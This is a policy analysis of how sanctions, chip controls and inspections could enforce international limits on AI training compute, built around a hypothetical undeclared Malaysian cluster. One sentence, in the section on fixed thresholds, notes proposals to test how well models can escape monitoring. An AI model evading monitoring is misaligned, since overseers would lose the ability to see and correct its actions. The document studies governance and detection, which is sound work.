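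*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with the United States and China. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. If the governing council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or "call for sanctions". Except in emergencies, members would have to try measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans before turning to cyberattacks or military force.

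The draft also forbids members from funding banned research or supplying it with chips. MIRI explains that this duty would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad. It therefore works like a primary sanction. A bank in a country outside the agreement would have no such duty, and the draft doesn't specify whether sanctions could extend to it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further in extending penalties to companies other than the AI developer. It would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power and check them against OFAC and United Nations sanctions lists. Cloud companies that failed to do this could face fines, bans on access or prosecution. Chip makers and their suppliers could lose export rights, access to markets or the components they need, and governments could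 coordinate sanctions on them. The paper cites as a precedent the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. But TD Bank had broken American rules in its American business, so the case is no precedent for punishing a foreign bank over a deal with no US link.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how to respond when the evidence is unclear. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate one site closely, demand more intrusive access or, in extreme cases, have the chips switched off during the investigation. Governments could also impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability. The paper does not specify what the penalty would be.

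*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these last three, but only on technical measures such as chip tracking and inspections. It leaves out what should happen after inspectors find a violation, so it does not show how many of the proposals would penalise banks. Two of the eight use financial intelligence, and both use it to trace chips.

Of these plans, only Al Ramiah and colleagues' spells out penalties for companies that serve a violator, specifically chip and cloud companies. The middle-power plan and MIRI's draft mention economic sanctions but aim them mainly at whoever is developing the dangerous AI, with force as a last resort.

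### Twenty thousand undeclared chips

Suppose an agreement requires owners to declare large clusters of AI chips, and a Malaysian data-centre company hides one with 20,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,250 each. At that price the hidden chips are worth about $625 million, not counting the building, power supply or networking cables.

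If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft published on the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that speed, the cluster's output over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, is:

20,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. The hidden cluster could perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. Whether that could break a training limit depends on the limit, and the proposed limits differ widely, as Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows.

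| Proposed limit on a training run | Proposals that use it | Time the cluster needs to reach it |
|---|---|---:|
| 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues | 35 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 15 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | Two others | 4 years |

A violation could count as "significant" if the undeclared chips could deliver 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. On the same assumptions, that takes about 3,250 H100s, worth roughly $100 million. The Malaysian cluster is six times that size. For smaller clusters, officials could weigh factors like those in the Iran rules, such as whether managers approved the violation, whether anyone tried to hide it and whether it was part of a pattern.

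This test measures the chips' capacity, so nobody has to prove how they were used. The offence is failing to declare the cluster, even if it is only running existing models, which MIRI's draft would allow in a monitored facility.

Officials would have to lower the threshold regularly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could get the same result after two years with a ninth of the operations, so the threshold would have to fall from 3,250 chips to about 360 to give the same protection.

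### Six rungs

The hypothetical ladder below arranges existing types of American penalty in sequence and applies them to the Malaysian case. The triggers, standards of proof and conditions for release are illustrative, and no government has adopted them.

| Target | Trigger | Standard of proof | Penalty | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reseller | Supplies an undeclared cluster, or cannot account for its chips | Reasonable grounds | No new chips, and no US loans above $10 million a year | Accounts for every chip |
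| 2. Data-centre operator | Hides a significant cluster, or refuses inspection | More likely than not | The same, then a freeze of its US assets | Inspectors monitor or remove the chips |
| 3. Developer | Knowingly trains a model above the limit | Clear evidence | Freeze of its US assets | Ends the run, surrenders the model and accepts a year of monitoring |
| 4. Insurer | Covers a listed operator after a warning | More likely than not that it knew or should have known | Conditions on its US accounts | Ends the cover |
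| 5. Bank | Handles a significant transaction for a listed operator or developer after a warning | The same as for the insurer | Conditions on its US accounts, then closure | Ends the business and reports to the Treasury for six months |
| 6. Host state | Protects a listed operator, or owns the cluster | Clear evidence, published | No new chips, then import restrictions | Admits inspectors and enforces the rules |

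The Commerce Department could stop chip supplies under its existing export controls. The cap on loans comes from the Iran Sanctions Act, which does not cover AI. A president could try to impose the loan cap, the freezes and the account closures under IEEPA by declaring a national emergency over undeclared AI training. An act of Congress would be a firmer legal basis and could also set the conditions for release from the penalties.

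A freeze would also cost an AI developer its American customers and its access to American cloud services.

The last rung is the hardest to impose under current law. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 already provides for restrictions on chips and imports when a country tolerates evasion. But a tariff on a country that protected hidden data centres would probably need a new law, because neither IEEPA nor the Graham Act would cover it.

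### How much proof?

The ladder would require stronger evidence for penalties that would do more harm if imposed by mistake. A reseller wrongly cut off from new chips would lose some sales, while a developer wrongly listed could go out of business. OFAC does not currently scale its standard of proof this way, and courts usually accept a reasonable basis as enough for any of its listings.

Officials could count evidence as "clear" only if at least two independent sources agreed. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how a data centre is using its chips: security features in the chips, devices that record the traffic between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A whistleblower's account of a training run would be much stronger if power readings matched it.

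A refused inspection is easier to prove than secret training. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself an offence. The Malaysian operator could then face a penalty even if nobody knew how it was using its chips.

The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It contains a stronger presumption, that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A similar rule might be reasonable for a developer, which knows how large its training run is, but not for a bank, which sees only the payments.

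Whatever standard of proof is set, some evidence will fall short of it. Suppose three companies each own 3,000 undeclared chips. Each cluster is below the threshold of 3,250, but together they are well above it. Investigators think there is a 40 percent chance that one person controls all three. If a penalty requires proof that common control is more likely than not, the companies escape it, and other owners learn to divide their chips in the same way. A partial penalty, such as a limit on new chips until the companies disclose their owners, would make dividing chips less attractive. It would also punish three innocent companies if the suspicion were wrong, so the limit should be easy to reverse.

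### Why banks come late

Renting the whole Malaysian cluster for 90 days would cost a customer about $86 million at $2 an hour for each chip, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations. The operator's bank would see about $29 million arrive each month from a technology company. Payments for a declared data centre would look the same, so the bank could not have known that anything was wrong.

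Once OFAC listed the operator, the bank would know. It might then have 45 days to end the relationship, the period OFAC allowed in 2020 for winding down dealings with Iran's financial sector. After that, a single month's rent would be large enough to count as a significant transaction.

This rule is narrower than the Russia order of December 2023, which can penalise a bank for a transaction it did not know was covered. A compute rule that broad would encourage over-compliance. Banks might refuse to lend to any data centre in Malaysia, including declared ones, because they could not check the chips themselves. The ladder would also need a general licence allowing payments for wages, electricity and the cluster's safe shutdown.

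The mildest penalty for a bank would be one of the account conditions in the Iran rules, such as advance approval of every payment, though these conditions are largely untested. Insurers could face similar conditions, since the Russia order already treats them as financial institutions. A lender might refuse to finance $625 million of chips without insurance, just as Asian buyers found it harder to ship Iranian oil after losing European insurance.

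These financial penalties could punish a training run or discourage the next one, but they would be too slow to reliably stop one in progress. Under MIRI's draft, a government accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. If the operator then had 45 days before its bank had to drop it as a customer, the cluster could perform 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in those 50 days, more than half of its 90-day total. The first notice to the operator should therefore include a demand to switch off the chips during the investigation, as Baker and colleagues suggest for extreme cases.

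### How a penalty ends

Each penalty needs a published condition for ending it, or the target has little reason to change. Trump's open-ended waiver of the Graham Act's tariffs is an example to avoid.

The rules on cyber and military action in MIRI's draft are a better model. A government that takes such action must publish why it is acting, which activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the prohibited activity has ended. Financial penalties could follow the same procedure. OFAC would remove a company from its list within a fixed period after inspectors confirm that it has met the conditions.

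Inspectors can count chips, so they can check whether a reseller or an operator has complied. A bank can show that it has closed an account. It is much harder to check that a developer has surrendered a model, because a model is a file and the developer may have kept a copy. A year of monitoring might reveal whether the developer was using a copy on a large scale, but it could not prove that no copy existed.

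### One country, a coalition or a treaty body

The United States could start such a ladder quickly and alone, because it controls dollar clearing and its export rules already cover most advanced chips. But it would be punishing foreigners for undeclared training while its own companies faced no equivalent limit. Other governments could reasonably see this as a way to protect American AI companies from competition, and China could order its companies not to comply, as it did over the five refineries.

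A coalition of middle powers could not close dollar accounts, but it could close accounts in its members' currencies. This would matter if the eurozone took part, because Matvos and Neiman found that euro correspondents were almost as common as dollar ones. The coalition might also control essential parts of the chip supply. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors.

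If members acted together, a superpower would find it harder to retaliate against them one at a time. Acting together would also be slower, unless members agreed in advance to impose each penalty automatically. Leicht doubts the plan could work against the United States, because he sees no way the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy.

American secondary sanctions are weakest against Chinese companies with little American business to lose. An agreement between the United States and China would close this gap. If Beijing enforced the same ladder of penalties, a violator could not escape them by switching from dollars to yuan.

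| | United States alone | Middle-power coalition | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Treasury and the Commerce Department | Members, following agreed red lines | Both governments, by consensus |
| Financial pressure | Dollar accounts | Accounts in members' currencies | Dollar and yuan accounts |
| Pressure on chip supply | American designs, software and tools | Depends on whether countries such as the Netherlands join | Most of the supply, if allies take part |
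| Main gap | Chinese banks and American AI companies | Dollar clearing | Violations by either government |

### Who would judge the United States and China?

If the United States alone ran the ladder of penalties, other governments could not use it against an American developer, because they cannot give orders to American banks.

MIRI's agreement would apply to the United States and China, but those two countries would at first be the only members of its governing council, which would act by consensus. Either could therefore block a finding against itself, or even a surprise inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council reflects where power lies and keeps the agreement flexible. Each country would also run its own verification programme and receive all the information the agreement's technical body collected.

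In practice, each superpower would judge the other. A member with credible evidence could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force, without waiting for the council to agree. The council would review any use of force afterwards, but the country that had acted could also block criticism of itself there. Members could take a dispute to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers have a veto.

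The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It has a council of 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the Security Council and the rest elected. Each member has one vote, and a majority can order an inspection or decide most other questions, so neither superpower could block such a decision against it with its own vote. But the council would depend on other countries to penalise the United States, and they could not cut American banks off from dollars. Their strongest measures would probably be to stop selling chip-making equipment to the United States and to ban American AI services from their markets.

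A technical body could at least publish what its inspectors found, such as 20,000 undeclared chips at a named site, and leave each government to choose a penalty. MIRI's draft allows the body to publish details if its director thinks this is necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction, but council members can veto the body's decisions. To hold the leading powers to account, the agreement would have to exempt findings of fact from that veto.

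Scher and colleagues also mention controls that don't require a judge, but leave them out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Or new chips could contain locks that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. A veto would not protect an accused country, because any of the others could stop its chips by withholding approval. But a rival could also do this without good evidence of a violation, and it would shut down hospitals' and companies' AI services along with any forbidden training run.

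## Would such penalties change what foreign chip buyers and AI developers do?

Financial penalties would probably deter a data-centre operator that needs American chips and dollar loans. Such penalties would do little to stop a small reseller that can reopen under another name, or a Chinese developer with state funding and domestic chips. Investigators would also have to find a violation before the training run ended, because a later penalty would not remove the trained model.

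### Three companies, one calculation

A company should obey if its expected loss from a penalty (p × L) is greater than its gain from the violation (G). The table applies this test to three imaginary companies, using invented figures for one year.

| | Small reseller | Data-centre operator | State-backed Chinese developer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gain from the violation (G) | $3 million | $5 million | $1 billion |
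| Loss if penalised (L) | $0.5 million | $60 million | $300 million |
| Chance of a penalty, as the company sees it (p) | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $0.25 million | $12 million | $240 million |
| Better choice | Violate | Obey | Violate |

The reseller buys 300 chips and sells them in China for a profit of $3 million. If the Commerce Department cuts him off, he can register a new company and find a new supplier for $500,000. It therefore pays him to carry on even if he is certain to lose the old company.

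A penalty on the owner personally is more of a threat. If a prison sentence or a freeze on his own assets would cost him the equivalent of $10 million, he should stop once he thinks the chance of being penalised is above 30 percent. But American authorities have to be able to reach him. In October 2026 they arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. An owner in Shenzhen with no American assets would have much less to fear.

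A data-centre operator rents out 20,000 chips, will need newer ones soon and has to renew a dollar loan. A Chinese customer offers it an extra $5 million a year for computing power that it has no licence to provide. Because a penalty would put its existing business at risk, the operator should refuse if it thinks the chance of one is above about 8 percent. Its lender makes detection more likely, because the lender has US accounts of its own and can ask who is renting the chips.

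If the customer offered $15 million, the operator would refuse only if it put the chance of being penalised above 25 percent. The operator would also have less to lose once it had repaid the loan and bought all the chips it wanted, so the threat is strongest while a data centre is still expanding.

The Chinese developer expects its model to be worth $1 billion a year, including what the government would pay to keep up with the United States. A penalty would cost it $300 million in foreign sales and rented computing, so it would still gain by going ahead even if the penalty were certain. Beijing could also punish the developer for obeying, as it threatened to punish companies that complied with the sanctions on the five refineries.

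The developer would have more to lose if it relied on American chips. If losing its supply of licensed H200s would cost it $1.5 billion a year, an 80 percent chance of a penalty would mean an expected loss of $1.2 billion, and it should obey. Selling chips to China therefore gives Washington something to withdraw. But the developer would keep the chips it already had and could use them for the forbidden training run.

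Chinese developers have already found ways round partial restrictions. DeepSeek built competitive models with chips that included some bought before the controls and some smuggled in, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. By August 2026 two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. These successes make it less likely that a state-backed developer would give in to a financial threat, though they do not show that Chinese chips alone would be enough.

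### How chips differ from oil

How well penalties would work depends partly on how many sellers a buyer can choose from. Iran's customers could buy oil from many other sellers, but an AI developer that wants advanced chips has very few to choose from.

| | Iranian oil | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Many other exporters | One dominant manufacturer, and three makers of the memory the chips need |
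| Substitutes | Other crude, for a few dollars more a barrel | Chinese chips, older chips or rented computing |
| Visibility | Satellites can see tankers, even if they hide their signals | Servers travel as ordinary cargo |
| Value of one violation | About $150 million for a large tanker's cargo | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a large cluster |
| After one success | Iran has to sell the next cargo | The developer keeps the model |

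Chips are easier to withhold than oil because they have fewer suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips use. But this scarcity also means that buyers lose more by complying. An Indian refinery that gave up Iranian oil lost a discount, while a developer that gives up its only source of advanced chips may be unable to train a leading model.

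Chips are also much easier to hide than oil. A large tanker carries about 2 million barrels, worth $150 million at $75 a barrel. The same money would buy 4,800 H100 chips at $31,250 each. They would fill about 600 servers, which could travel in one large cargo aircraft.

The biggest difference from oil sanctions is that a limit on AI training can fail because of one missed training run. Iran needed the equivalent of about 325 large tanker loads to export 650 million barrels in a year, so the United States could miss a few and still seriously damage Iran's income.

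*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why governments could not easily reverse that failure. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, notes that training a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can then run it. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training produces many copies, which makes deletion even harder to prove. Barnett concludes that governments need to prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing them afterwards would be far harder.

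A penalty imposed after a model has been trained could still hurt a company that sells AI services. Its model would soon fall behind its competitors', and it would need more chips to train the next one. The prospect of losing those chips might deter it from breaking the limit. But if the limit was meant to stop anyone from creating a model that could help build biological weapons, punishing the developer afterwards would not remove the danger.

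### What investigators can see

Financial records can reveal a hidden project because large-scale training is expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost several billion dollars if a developer spread it over many small sites to avoid notice. A developer that split its purchases to stay below reporting limits would resemble a money launderer who splits up deposits, and investigators already know how to look for that pattern. If they then inspected one site, they might find evidence of the others.

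Barnett is less confident, because smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Their owner still has to pay for buildings, electricity and staff, but those payments could look like those of many other kinds of business.

Shipping and payment records have often revealed smuggling too late. In the ALX case, prosecutors brought charges in August 2025 over exports that allegedly began in October 2022. A buyer could have completed eleven 90-day training runs in that time.

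Electricity use and cooling equipment can reveal a large data centre more quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. They cite a computer program that identified every data centre above that size in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones, including one of 3.2 megawatts.

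The hidden Malaysian cluster of 20,000 H100s would use about 20 megawatts, so officials could probably find it by satellite unless the owner disguised it. A cluster of 3,250, the size that counts as significant under the hypothetical penalty ladder, would use little more than 3 megawatts, so officials might struggle to find it even if they set a penalty for hiding it.

Investigators could also look into who owns the world's chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 50 clusters like the Malaysian one. Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment could provide further leads. However, even inspections could miss a site that was underwater or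 had very good security.

Tracking a chip shows where it is, but not who is using it. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. To tell them apart, investigators need the cloud company's customer records.

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can use data such as power consumption and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy. But this result comes from tests with cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

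Each cloud company also sees only its own part of a customer's activity. A developer can split its work between companies in several countries or move it to its own chips. These records would therefore make a penalty more likely for the data-centre operator in the example, but hardly more likely for a developer using its own chips in China.

### How a fixed threshold loses force

A limit of 10²⁶ operations becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a run of 10²⁶ operations a year later with:

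10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

The researchers reached this estimate by placing 179 models on a common scale of ability, based on 38 tests. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to work out how much ability improves when developers use the same methods with more computing power. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. The three families gave very different results, so the estimated yearly gain ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold.

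Other estimates are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the same threefold yearly gain as Scher and colleagues. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

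| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (Ho and colleagues, low) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1.9-fold (from Patel and Han) | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, central) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 50-fold (Ho and colleagues, high) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

Patel and Han's result may understate progress in large training runs, because their largest run used only 10¹⁹ operations. Many new methods help little at small scales and much more at large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*.

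Greater efficiency also makes violations harder to detect. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s and 32 megawatts. After a year of sixfold progress, 5,400 chips and about 5 megawatts would be enough, and a facility of that size is too small for satellites to detect reliably. After two years, the developer would need 900 chips.

The cost of the chips, about $1 billion for the original 32,500, would also fall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Together with sixfold progress in methods, that would cut the cost to about $130 million after one year, which many more companies could afford.

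Some leading models are already below the limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models at the time of their release. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in training methods. The two proposed treaties with a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have allowed most of these models.

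On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That is fair, but a limit is still weak if it misses models only slightly behind the best.

Governments could lower the limit. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had been recommending a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this could burden smaller developers and help richer ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure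 a few days later showed that some leading models had needed less than a tenth of his estimate.

Even a lower limit would leave gaps. Ansari describes how a developer can stay below a limit by improving an existing model or by transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one. A developer can also give a finished model more computing time for each task, which improves its answers without more training.

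Anthropic proposes testing what models can do, how well they can escape monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. These tests would identify dangerous models better than an operation count, but they depend on the developer letting the evaluators in. Officials would still need a limit on undeclared chips to catch a developer that hid its work.

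### Would the penalties backfire?

Critics argue that chip controls encourage China to make its own chips. CSIS notes that Beijing has used earlier controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Financial penalties would add to that motive, but most of it already comes from the controls. Limits on the sale of chip-making equipment can slow China's effort to make its own chips.

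But even if Chinese factories cannot make enough chips to replace all the foreign ones, they could make enough for a forbidden project by one developer that the government favours. Tang and Tran's figures imply that these factories would make somewhat fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would need roughly 32,500, less than a tenth of that output.

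Retaliation is a more immediate danger. China could restrict rare earth exports, or punish foreign banks that refuse to serve a listed developer. Washington could reduce the risk by concentrating on resellers and data centres outside China, where the threat of penalties is also more likely to work. But if it spared large Chinese developers and their banks, those companies would learn that they were safe, as China's largest banks have learned over Iranian oil.

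Chip tracking could also provoke a response. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. CSIS warns that built-in controls could lead customers in other countries to choose suppliers they consider more neutral.

Cloud companies might also turn away lawful customers. Suppose a start-up in Vietnam would bring a cloud company $3,000 in profit, and checking the start-up's owners costs $1,000. If there is still a one in 20,000 chance after the check that the start-up is a front and will cost the company $60 million in other business, the expected loss is another $3,000. The company should refuse the start-up because the expected costs total $4,000, more than the profit.

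Exempting small customers would help. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule does this by setting a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s. But if officials cut the threshold sixfold after a year, to about 127 H100s, to keep pace with training methods, cloud companies would have to check many more universities and start-ups. Some customers that were refused might buy their own chips, which would undermine enforcement. Barnett recommends renting computing power to small users because chips in a few large data centres are easier to track.

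The charge that Washington is protecting American companies is the hardest to answer. A 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A foreign company could therefore be cut off by its bank for hiding a project that federal law did not require an American competitor to report.

The penalties would look less like protectionism if American developers faced the same limits and inspections as everyone else. At least one American company has supported rules that would burden it. McCandlish said that Anthropic's proposed threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. But those rules would regulate large models rather than forbid them.

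### Cutting off chips at the source

A financial penalty, such as a threat to the buyer's bank, is meant to make a violation unprofitable, so it fails against a developer that values the model highly enough. Denying the developer chips, if it succeeds, works however much the developer would gain from them.

Tracking new AI chips is practical because few factories can make them. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. Inspectors could follow each AI chip from the factory to an approved data centre, and governments could stop production at any factory that refused inspection. Barnett recommends keeping production concentrated by restricting sales of chip-making equipment to countries unlikely to accept future inspections.

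Controls on chip manufacturers can fail if a manufacturer does not know who its real customer is. CSIS reports that the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Penalties on the owners of those companies, and on anyone who knowingly financed them, could support the controls, but TSMC would be better placed to stop the order before it made the chips.

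Cutting off new chips would not affect those already in use. The United States could stop suppliers from repairing them, but the effect would be slow. If 5 percent of the chips in a 20,000-chip cluster failed each year and the owner could not replace them, more than 17,000 would still work after three years. Remote off-switches would act faster, but Ansari cites an estimate that the hardware for them would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

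Financial penalties are therefore most useful against companies outside China that already own chips and rent them out. If the data-centre operator in the example took on the forbidden customer, cutting off its supply of new chips would threaten its expansion, and the risk of penalties for its lender could stop it from refinancing its debt. Neither step would switch off the operator's 20,000 chips, so the local authorities would still have to act if the customer's training run was under way.
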